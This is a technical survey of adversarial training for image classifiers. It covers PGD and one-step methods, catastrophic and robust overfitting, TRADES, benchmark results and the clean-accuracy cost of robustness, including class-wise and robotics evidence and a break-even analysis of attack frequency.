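For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale and took seven attack steps of size 2. For example, the random start might shift brightness values of 100, 3 and 200 by +5, −2 and −7. If the gradient at the shifted values is 0.30, −0.01 and 0.80, the first step uses only the signs and moves each shift by 2, to +7, −4 and −5. A shift of −4 would take the second value below 0, so the program limits it to −3. The three values are now 107, 0 and 195. If the first value's gradient is positive again, the next step would take its shift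 to +9, and the program clips it to +8 to stay within the budget.

The loss of a deep network can have many separate maxima within the budget, and PGD might stop at one well below the highest. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at maxima that were far apart but had very similar loss values, and no run found an exceptionally high one. They therefore conjectured that a network trained to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients.

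### The price of an update

An ordinary weight update needs one gradient pass, which runs the image forward through the network and then backward to compute the gradient. Each attack step adds another pass, so one-step training needs two per update, seven-step training needs eight, and ten-step training needs eleven. The extra passes take somewhat less computation, because an attack needs the gradient with respect to the image but not the weights. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the usual ten-step attack makes each update take nine times as much computation.

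That is tolerable for small images but a serious obstacle for large models, so researchers have spent years trying to match PGD's protection with a single step.

### Why cheap training suddenly fails

One-step training can fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under multi-step attacks drops almost to zero partway through training, while accuracy under the one-step training attack stays high or rises. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a network known to fail in this way and saved its weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. In a second run with more frequent saves, the drop took only 75 batches, about a fifth of one pass through the training data.

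The collapse does not show up in the training loss. Even a multi-step attack can miss it if the attack is too weak. Robust accuracy measured with three-step PGD was as high as 86% after the collapse.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, trace the collapse to the fixed length of the attack step. Training tests the network at only one distance from each image, so the network can lower its loss by bending its decision boundary around that one spot. When they attacked a collapsed network with single steps of different lengths, its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255. PGD takes short steps, so it finds the region where the network fails, which a long step jumps over. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the failure to a planted backdoor, in which a network responds to a secret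 mark instead of the image's content. On this account, the network has learned to recognise the pattern of the attack.

Pan explains why further training doesn't repair the damage. The experiment also tracked a running average of the weights, which changes slowly and stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from these averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the robust accuracy. Training follows the slope of the loss, and the loss is almost flat along this line, so there is little to push the weights back.

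The obvious repair is to reset the weights to their running average when robust accuracy drops. Pan built this into a one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed without the reset, but none did with it, and average robust accuracy with the reset was 50.45%. In one run, resetting after a drop of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.6%. Waiting for a drop of 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch and left the network at 7.9%, because the average by then included some of the damaged weights. The reset doesn't work for plain one-step training, because its average eventually drifts too. Pan also calculates that seeing no collapses in four runs is consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

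Teymourian and colleagues try to prevent the collapse by varying the step length. Their method compares the image gradients before and after the attack step, both of which training computes anyway. A large difference means the loss is curving sharply, so the method shortens later steps. It also draws a random step length for each brightness value. In one run, a related comparison of the two gradients began to show signs of the collapse about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly diverged.

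Varying the step helped most on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images with fine textures. SORA reached 35.5% robust accuracy there. N-FGSM, an older method that adds strong random noise before its single step, reached only 1.9%, although it works well on CIFAR-10. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the older methods and found none that worked well on both datasets. Good results on CIFAR-10 are therefore weak evidence that a fast method is safe to use elsewhere.

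*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared over twenty methods, using the same small networks, training schedule and data for each. The table gives the training time on CIFAR-10 for six of these methods, and their robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes |
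|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 |
| Plain one-step | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 |
| One-step with a random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 |
| NuAT, which penalises inconsistent outputs | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 |
| LIET, which removes label information | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 |

LIET comes within half a point of PGD on all three datasets in less than half the time. NuAT does so on CIFAR-10 but not on the two harder datasets, which is another reason to distrust results from a single dataset.

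The benchmark also makes the unstable methods look better than they are. Pan and Yao keep the version of each network that scored best under ten-step PGD on held-out pictures, so a later collapse doesn't affect the reported score. Plain one-step training collapsed around epoch 20 of 100 in Pan's experiments with the same setup, so its 37.3% probably comes from a network in the first fifth of training. Choosing by PGD score can also fail. A method called ELLE averaged 50.7% under ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs. At least one run had apparently learned to defeat PGD without becoming robust.

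### TRADES

PGD training, as Mądry and colleagues set it up, uses only attacked images, so it has no dial for choosing between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built one by splitting the robust error into two parts. A picture counts towards the robust error if some perturbation within the budget makes the model wrong. Either the model is wrong about the clean picture already, or it is right but a decision boundary lies within reach of the attacker. Therefore

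robust error = natural error + boundary error.

A large CIFAR-10 network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 12.7% of unmodified images (the natural error) and 53.0% of images under a 20-step PGD attack (the robust error). The difference of 40.3 percentage points is the boundary error, the share of images that the network classified correctly until they were attacked. These images made up more than three quarters of the failures under attack.

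Training can't minimise these two errors directly, because they are counts, and a count has no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues replaced each with a smooth loss:

L(f(x), y) + β max_δ L(f(x), f(x + δ)).

Here f(x) is the network's output for the clean picture. The first term penalizes wrong labels. The second measures the difference between the outputs for the clean and the attacked picture, so it is large when a small perturbation can change the answer. It doesn't involve the label, so a network can keep it small by giving both pictures the same wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues, who call the method TRADES, proved that the robust error can't exceed the best possible natural error by more than a bound of this form, and that no better bound holds for every dataset and model.

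The attack in the second term again uses PGD, but the program first adds a tiny amount of random noise to the clean picture. Without the noise, the two outputs would be identical and the gradient would be zero, so the attack couldn't start.

The weight β sets how much the second term counts. At β = 0 this is ordinary training. A large β pushes the decision boundary away from the training pictures, even where that makes some clean answers wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values:

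| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β rises, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Going from 0.1 to 1 raises robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4, while going from 1 to 5 raises robust accuracy by 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5. On handwritten digits, an easier task, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

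With β = 6 and a larger network, TRADES gave a natural error of 15.1% and a boundary error of 28.3%. The natural error was 2.4 points higher than with the training method of Mądry and colleagues, and the boundary error was 12 points lower. TRADES was still in use in 2024, when Bartoldson and colleagues trained their record network with it at β = 5.

### Robust accuracy from 2017 to 2026

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly, 56.1% under the one-step attack and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean pictures. Attackers who couldn't see the weights did less damage. The robust network got 64.2% right when they computed their perturbations on a separately trained robust copy, and 86.0% when they used a copy with ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues also trained a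 handwritten digit network, which got 89.3% right under the strongest attack they tried, at ε = 0.3. With ordinary training, it got only 6.4% right under the one-step attack.

AutoAttack gives a fairer comparison across the years. Most of the figures below come from the late-2020 leaderboard on RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, and the last row comes from *VanillaBench*. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or very slightly less for TRADES.

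| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Best in late 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Best in mid-2026 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

The gain from 0% to 44% is real protection. AutoAttack lowered the 2017 result by less than two points, so the conjecture about PGD has held up well for this network. Many other defences from the same years did much worse. Zhang and colleagues list five whose gradients were hidden from attackers, and stronger attacks reduced all five to 15% accuracy or less.

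Later improvements came largely from bigger networks and much more training data, including synthetic images. Progress has slowed. Robust accuracy rose by 22 points between the 2017 network and late 2020, and has risen by 9 since then. All the RobustBench models in *VanillaBench* date from 2024 or earlier. The most robust of them on ImageNet, where the budget is only 4/255, reaches 62.1% robust accuracy.

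An attacker with full knowledge of the best CIFAR-10 network can still make it misclassify about a quarter of all pictures, with changes of at most 3% of the brightness range. Standard models classify almost all of the unaltered pictures correctly.

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing power would close the gap. They trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million artificial pictures, fitted curves to the results, and used the curves to plan a network that reached 74% robust accuracy, three points above the previous record. Training it took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The curves level off near 90%, however much computing power is added. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors of the time.

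They put human performance at about 90% too, because some attacked pictures no longer show what their label says. AutoAttack changed one picture of a horse so much that people no longer called it a horse. A budget of 8/255 is evidently large enough to change what a 32 × 32 picture shows, and a network that keeps the original label would then be wrong by human standards. The 90% ceiling is a rough estimate, because the study with people was small and the forecast assumes today's training methods. It still suggests that the best networks, which are about 25 points short of 100%, are only about 15 points short of the achievable maximum.

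### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training has another, slower failure, which affects PGD training as well as methods that need less compute. Accuracy under attack on new pictures peaks and then declines, while the loss on the training pictures keeps falling. Rice, Wong and Kolter documented this in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) and called it robust overfitting. Ordinary training, by contrast, can often continue long after the network fits its training set without lowering test accuracy.

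The remedy is to test the network on attacked held-out pictures during training and keep the version that does best. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014, after noticing that the error on clean held-out digits stayed flat while the error on attacked ones still changed. Rice and colleagues found that stopping PGD training early gave about as much robustness as nearly all the later methods meant to improve on it. Their network scores 53.4% on RobustBench, slightly above TRADES at 53.1%, though their network is also larger. Some of the apparent advantage of TRADES may therefore have come from comparing it with networks trained for too long.

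Averaging the weights over many updates also helps. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it raised the robust accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 from 44.3% to 50.5%, a bigger gain than most changes to the attack have produced.

### Beyond the trained perturbations

Adversarial training protects against the perturbations used in training, and its min-max objective covers only those. Mądry and colleagues tested their networks with perturbation budgets above and below the one used in training. Smaller budgets caused no more errors than the training budget did. On handwritten digits, accuracy dropped sharply just beyond the training budget of ε = 0.3.

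Robust accuracy falls as the budget grows, so choosing a larger budget from the start is not an easy solution. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for small PGD-trained networks on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 47.0% at a budget of 8/255, 33.3% at 12/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255, where guessing would give 10%. At a large enough budget, the task becomes impossible for any model, because an attacker who can change every pixel value by half the brightness range can turn every picture into the same uniform grey.

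Changing the norm also weakens the protection. A network trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is not trained on pictures in which one pixel changes drastically and the rest stay the same, but an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows such changes. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the ℓ∞ leaderboard and found an average gap of 23.5 points when the attacker could use the worst of several norms. Rotating or slightly deforming a picture is another kind of change, and it often exceeds any small budget in either norm.

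Adversarial training has mixed results on common corruptions. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that it improves accuracy under noise and most kinds of blur but reduces it under fog and low contrast. Yin and colleagues saw the same pattern after training with noise. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) that the outcome depends on the budget. With a well-chosen budget, much smaller than those used to defend against attackers, adversarial training improved average accuracy on corrupted pictures more than training with Gaussian noise did. A network trained for the strongest defence against attackers is therefore unlikely to be the best choice for bad weather.

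## How much accuracy does it cost?

RobustBench lists no standard models, so a reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% there can't tell whether the defence lowered accuracy by two points or ten. *VanillaBench*, by Niklas Bunzel, measures how far the clean accuracy of each of RobustBench's 186 defended models falls below that of several kinds of standard model.

### Which standard model?

The table gives the average cost in percentage points.

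| Setting | Defended models | Mean clean accuracy | Cost against the best standard model | Cost against the median | Cost against a matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

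The best and median standard models come from Papers with Code, a public collection of leaderboards. The best models score 99.5% on CIFAR-10, 96.1% on CIFAR-100 and 91.0% on ImageNet. For the last column, Bunzel looked up the standard accuracy of each defended model's architecture, or of a similar one.

Someone choosing a model for a product could use the best standard model, so the accuracy they lose by choosing a defended model is the gap between the two. But the best standard model usually has a different design and has often learned from far more images, so much of that gap doesn't come from the defence. CoCa, which scored 91.0% on ImageNet, learned from billions of images outside that dataset. Comparing models with the same architecture removes the difference in design, so the gap is closer to the effect of the defence itself.

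The median depends on which models are on the leaderboard. Accuracy on the ImageNet leaderboard ranges from 38.1% to 91.0%, because it includes models trained on only one or a few examples of each class. The most robust ImageNet model has a clean accuracy of 78.8%, which is 12.2 points below the best entry but only 3.8 below the median.

For 94 of the 184 models he matched, Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for the exact architecture, so he used that of a related architecture as a proxy. On CIFAR-10, the proxy for WideResNet-70-16, a large network, is a smaller network that scores 95.34%. Another small network in the same family scores 96.0%, so the proxy probably makes the loss of accuracy look too small.

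On CIFAR-100, *VanillaBench* seems to contain an outright mistake that overstates the accuracy drop. It puts the most robust model, which has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, 20.21 points below its proxy. That would make the proxy's accuracy 95.34%, exactly the CIFAR-10 figure, although a closely related standard network reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. Compared with that network, the drop would be 5.6 points. The average CIFAR-100 drop of 17.5 points is therefore probably too high. It falls to 14.0 if only the ten models with an exact match are counted. The same restriction gives drops of 7.9 and 4.0 points in the two CIFAR-10 settings and leaves ImageNet at 8.5, since all 30 models there have exact matches.

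A few defended models are more accurate than their matched standard networks, by at most 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10, this happens only in comparisons that use proxies. On ImageNet, the standard networks' accuracy figures come from an older training recipe, and a newer one would raise them. About a quarter of the defended models in the two ℓ∞ CIFAR settings were trained on extra data, which can hide some of the accuracy loss.

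The benchmark's figure captions don't match its tables. According to one caption, no defended CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the tables give an average of 87.5%. Another caption gives a reference accuracy of 93.58% for ImageNet, which is higher than the accuracy of the best model in the tables. The tables are the safer source because they are consistent with one another.

### The best models and the trend

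The ten most robust models in each setting lose less accuracy than the average defended model. Compared with the best standard model, they lose 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, 5.7 under the ℓ2 budget, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet. This is consistent with a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, which appears when everything else stays fixed, as when Zhang and colleagues varied β in TRADES. A bigger network with more data can improve both.

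A small drop in accuracy can mean many more mistakes. The most robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.4% of clean images, about thirteen times the 0.5% for the best standard model.

The loss of accuracy has shrunk over time. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of newly published defended models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, and the gap to the best standard model at the time shrank from 25.0 to 13.7 points. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 12.4 points in 2019, 14.9 in 2020, 6.3 in 2023 and 8.1 in 2024. The gaps narrowed partly because standard accuracy stopped rising on these leaderboards, in 2020 for CIFAR-10 and in 2022 for ImageNet. The yearly averages also depend on which models researchers submitted. They end in 2024, so the present loss may be smaller.

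### Budget, norm and task

Leaderboard models differ in architecture and training method, so it is hard to isolate how the accuracy loss depends on the budget. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained the same networks from scratch at several budgets, with the same 90-epoch schedule each time. The table shows how many points of clean accuracy each network lost on ImageNet. The wide network is a ResNet-50 with twice the usual width.

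| ℓ∞ budget | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1/255 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 2/255 | 10.2 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| 4/255 | 17.3 | 11.9 | 8.6 |
| 8/255 | 27.7 | 21.3 | 16.2 |

For ResNet-50, each doubling of the budget multiplies the accuracy loss by about 1.8. Larger networks lose less at every budget, and this also holds under the ℓ2 norm. At an ℓ2 budget of 3, ShuffleNet, a small network designed for phones, lost 21.4 percentage points, ResNet-50 lost 13.0, and a version of ResNet-50 four times as wide lost 8.2. Very small budgets barely reduce accuracy. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.03, ResNet-50 stayed at 75.8%, and the double-width network rose from 77.0% to 77.3%.

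The choice of norm affects how much accuracy is lost mainly through the size of the perturbations it allows. In *VanillaBench*, robust training on CIFAR-10 lowers accuracy about half as much in the ℓ2 setting as in the ℓ∞ setting, but the ℓ∞ budget allows perturbations more than three times as long. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, training with an ℓ2 budget of 3 lowers accuracy about as much as training with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

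The training method also affects how much accuracy is lost. Teymourian and colleagues compared fast methods on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet at 8/255. N-FGSM gave 49.4% clean and 15.5% robust accuracy, while their own method, SORA, gave 57.3% and 18.6%. In this case, N-FGSM's clean accuracy was about eight points lower than its level of robustness required.

Adversarial training tends to lower accuracy more on tasks with more classes. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), it lowered the clean accuracy of ResNet-18, a small network, from 94.6% to 84.0% on CIFAR-10 (a loss of 10.5 points) and from 75.2% to 57.2% on CIFAR-100 (18.0 points). The number of classes may not be the whole reason, because CIFAR-100 has 500 training pictures per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000.

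The loss of accuracy seems to depend more on how similar the classes look than on how many there are. In *Directional Adversarial Training for Cost Sensitive Deep Learning Classification Applications* (2019), which compares tasks with only two classes, adversarial training greatly lowered clean accuracy when the classes looked alike, but had much less effect when they looked different, as aeroplanes and horses do. Handwritten digits are an easy case despite having ten classes. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), all the networks, with and without a defence, classify over 99.4% of clean digits correctly, so any accuracy lost to a defence is less than 0.6 percentage points.

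### Some classes pay much more than others

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compares the class-by-class error rates of a small CIFAR-10 network under standard training and under PGD training at 8/255. The standard network misclassified every attacked picture. The table shows the two classes with the highest clean error rates under standard training and the two with the lowest.

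| Class | Clean error, standard | Clean error, defended | Cost in points | Robust accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 | 17.3% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 | 33.6% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 | 65.7% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 | 59.2% |

The classes that lose the most accuracy also gain the least protection. Accuracy on cats falls 23.5 points on clean pictures and rises 17.3 points under attack, while accuracy on ships falls 2.9 points and rises 59.2. CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures of each class, so a shortage of cats in the training data can't be the cause.

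Xu and colleagues explain the imbalance using two classes with different spreads. In a one-dimensional version, the hard class follows a bell curve centred at +2 with a standard deviation of 2, and the easy class follows one centred at −2 with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier assigns everything above a threshold to the hard class. The threshold with the fewest errors is −0.34, which misclassifies 12.1% of the hard class and 4.8% of the easy class.

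If an attacker can move any example by 1, the worst attack moves every example towards the other class, which is the same as moving the two centres to +1 and −1. The best threshold for these shifted classes is +0.24. On clean examples, this threshold misclassifies 18.9% of the hard class but only 1.3% of the easy one. The threshold moves towards the hard class because its members are spread out, so shifting the boundary in that direction misclassifies fewer examples than shifting it into a more crowded region.

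The model predicts that the easy class will gain clean accuracy, but in the experiment even cars and ships lost some. The model therefore explains why some classes lose more accuracy than others, but it doesn't explain the whole loss.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also finds that adversarial training widens the accuracy gaps between classes. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that accuracy under attack differs between classes by up to 6 points on handwritten digits, 40 to 50 points on several sets of small images, and about 80 points on ImageNet.

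Differences in robustness between classes don't seem to shrink in more robust models. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) computed a robustness score for each class in 22 RobustBench models, using the model's confidence instead of an attack. Cats had the lowest score in 76% of the CIFAR-10 models, and models with a higher overall score tended to have larger differences between classes.

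Researchers have proposed several remedies, most of which give the hard classes more weight in training. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* compares seven of them on CIFAR-10. Under standard training, the worst class has a clean accuracy of 86.3%. Ordinary adversarial training lowers this to 63.9%, and the best remedy raises it only to 72.3%. The remedies help more under attack, where the paper's own method raises the worst class's accuracy from 16.8% to 31.0%.

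### A bad trade for robots

A robot acts on its network's outputs many times a second, so where and when errors occur can matter more than their average rate. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, using a wheeled carrier robot that follows a person from about a metre away. One network detects hand gestures in camera images that tell the robot to start or stop following. Another uses a laser scanner's measurements of the distance to nearby objects in 541 directions to select one of seven movements.

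The researchers trained three versions of the gesture network on 1,825 pictures with the fast gradient sign method, using perturbation limits of 0, 1 and 2 brightness steps. Their accuracy on clean held-out pictures was 98.4%, 92.8% and 71.9%, respectively. The researchers then ran the robot through seven scenarios, some with artificial lighting, direct sunlight or an operator in a surgical mask. The networks trained with limits of 0 and 1 each made two mistakes that switched the robot on or off. The network trained with a limit of 2 made 18, including four in a scenario where the robot was supposed to stay idle.

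The defence also gave very little protection. At a budget of 2, the network's accuracy on attacked training pictures was 32.5%, no better than guessing among three gestures. This may be partly because the researchers retrained only the last few layers of a network already trained on ImageNet.

The movement network was trained with a stricter method, never to drive forward on any reading in specified sets of laser readings that show an obstacle within 20 centimetres. The training program computes the range of outputs that a whole set of readings could produce, rather than searching for a bad reading with an attack, so the finished network comes with a guarantee. There were three levels of strictness. The first applied the rule when at least three neighbouring laser rays showed an obstacle, the second applied it when at least one ray did, and the third covered more readings of the surroundings.

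| Training | Clean accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The level 1 network failed to drive around boxes and along a narrow hallway, and the level 2 network also failed to pass through a gate. All these failures happened while the robot was moving forward, close to the situations that the rule covers. The average loss of 8 to 11 points therefore occurred mostly in the manoeuvres that need the most care. The standard network was the only one to complete every scenario, but the researchers found a set of laser readings that made it drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead.

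Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested whether newer methods changed the earlier conclusion. They trained 456 models, including larger networks, vision transformers and networks trained with adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the weights as well as the images during training.

One task was steering a simulated car from camera images. The training data came from summer and winter, and each network drove 200 test runs in those seasons and 200 more in autumn and at night. Most of the standard networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. No network adversarially trained at a large budget could drive safely. Adversarial training also made the networks drive worse in the unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn, so in this task it made them less robust to natural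 changes.

The gesture task gave more encouraging results. This time the researchers retrained all the layers. They measured clean accuracy on 459 new pictures that resembled real use, and robust accuracy on the older pictures, with a multi-step attack at 8/255. Because the two measurements use different pictures, a network's robust accuracy can be higher than its clean accuracy.

| Gesture network | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
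|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| Small transformer | 0 | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large transformer | 0 | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large transformer, weights also disturbed | 8/255 | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Some of the other robust accuracies mean very little. Several ResNets trained at 8/255 scored about 44% under attack and 42% on clean pictures. A network that always answered "idle" would score roughly the same, and no attack could lower its score because its answer wouldn't depend on the picture.

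The researchers concluded that the loss of clean accuracy still outweighed the improvements from the newer methods by an order of magnitude. The driving results fit that conclusion, as do the results from the laser task, where no network with a safety guarantee reached the 80% accuracy that the robot needs, even with sixteen times as many weights. The large transformer's results fit it less well. The defended version lost only 5.2 points compared with the best standard network, and was more accurate on clean pictures than the same transformer with standard training. But its clean accuracy was still just under the 90% that earlier tests suggested the robot needs, and the attack was weaker than AutoAttack.

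### How common would attacks have to be?

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often someone attacks. Suppose an attacker disturbs a share q of the inputs and leaves the rest alone. Let c be the accuracy cost and R the defended model's robust accuracy. If the standard model gets every attacked input wrong, the defended model gains qR on attacked inputs and loses (1 − q)c on clean ones. It makes fewer mistakes overall when

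q > c / (c + R).

The most robust CIFAR-10 model loses 99.50 − 93.60 = 5.90 points of accuracy on clean pictures (c) and gets 75.28% of attacked pictures right (R). It therefore matches the standard model's overall accuracy when 5.90/(5.90 + 75.28), or about 7%, of pictures are attacked. If 73 of 1,000 pictures are attacked, both models get about 922 right. If only 10 are attacked, the standard model gets about 985 right and the robust model about 934.

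The table applies the formula to the most robust model in each *VanillaBench* setting. All four models include MeanSparse, a modification made after training.

| Setting | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Break-even against the best standard model | Break-even against the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 7% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4% | 4% |
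| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 32% | 26% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 16% | 6% |

On ImageNet, the share of inputs that must be attacked before a robust model makes fewer mistakes than a standard one varies from 6% to 16%, depending on which standard model is used for comparison. Few ordinary systems face attacks on even 6% of their inputs, so if all mistakes were equally harmful, the standard model would usually be the better choice.

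But mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Misfiling a holiday photograph does much less harm than letting an intruder past a face-recognition lock. If a successful attack does L times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the break-even share becomes c/(c + LR). With L = 100, the CIFAR-10 figure drops from 7% to 0.08%, or about one input in 1,300.

The formula also assumes an attacker who knows the model's weights and stays within the budget. An attacker without the weights will sometimes fail against the standard model too. If the standard model keeps accuracy S under attack, R − S replaces R in the formula and the break-even share rises. An attacker who exceeds the budget or uses another kind of change lowers R, which also makes the defence less worthwhile. The clean accuracies come from benchmark pictures, so they leave out losses like those of the simulated car in autumn.

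Finally, attackers choose their targets, and the break-even share varies by class. Calculated from Xu and colleagues' results for each class, it is about 5% for ships and 6% for cars, but 33% for dogs and 58% for cats. In a system that mainly has to recognise cats, that network's defence would raise overall accuracy only if most of the pictures were under attack.

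## Why does robustness cost accuracy, and must it?

Researchers disagree about whether the loss of accuracy comes from the task itself or from how networks are trained. If the task makes accuracy and robustness conflict, no training method can eliminate the loss. If the cause is too few training images or a poor training objective, more data or a better objective could eliminate it. Both sides have proved theorems, which are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the data.

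### A task where the cost is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

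With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations, so a classifier that uses this average is 99.87% accurate.

Now suppose an attacker may change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. Subtracting 0.06y from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average now almost always has the wrong sign, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The attacker cannot flip the strong feature's sign, because that would require moving it by more than 1.

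Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier faces this problem. If its clean accuracy on this task is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against an attacker with ε ≥ 2η is at most

pδ / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, robust accuracy can be at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

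The proof relies on the attack making the weak features of a +1 example look exactly like those of a −1 example. In 5% of clean inputs, the strong feature points to the wrong label, while the weak features are drawn for the correct one. A classifier that errs on 1% of all clean inputs can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. The attack creates the same kind of conflict in 95% of inputs, but there the strong feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish these conflicts from the clean ones, so it still follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time, and a fifth of 95% is 19%.

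For linear classifiers, Tsipras and colleagues also proved that adversarial training gives the weak features no weight. Each one contributes 0.03 on average, and the attacker can reduce that by 0.06. The trained classifier has 95% accuracy with or without an attack, so the defence lowers accuracy by 4.87 points. More data would not help, because the classifier is already the best available under attack.

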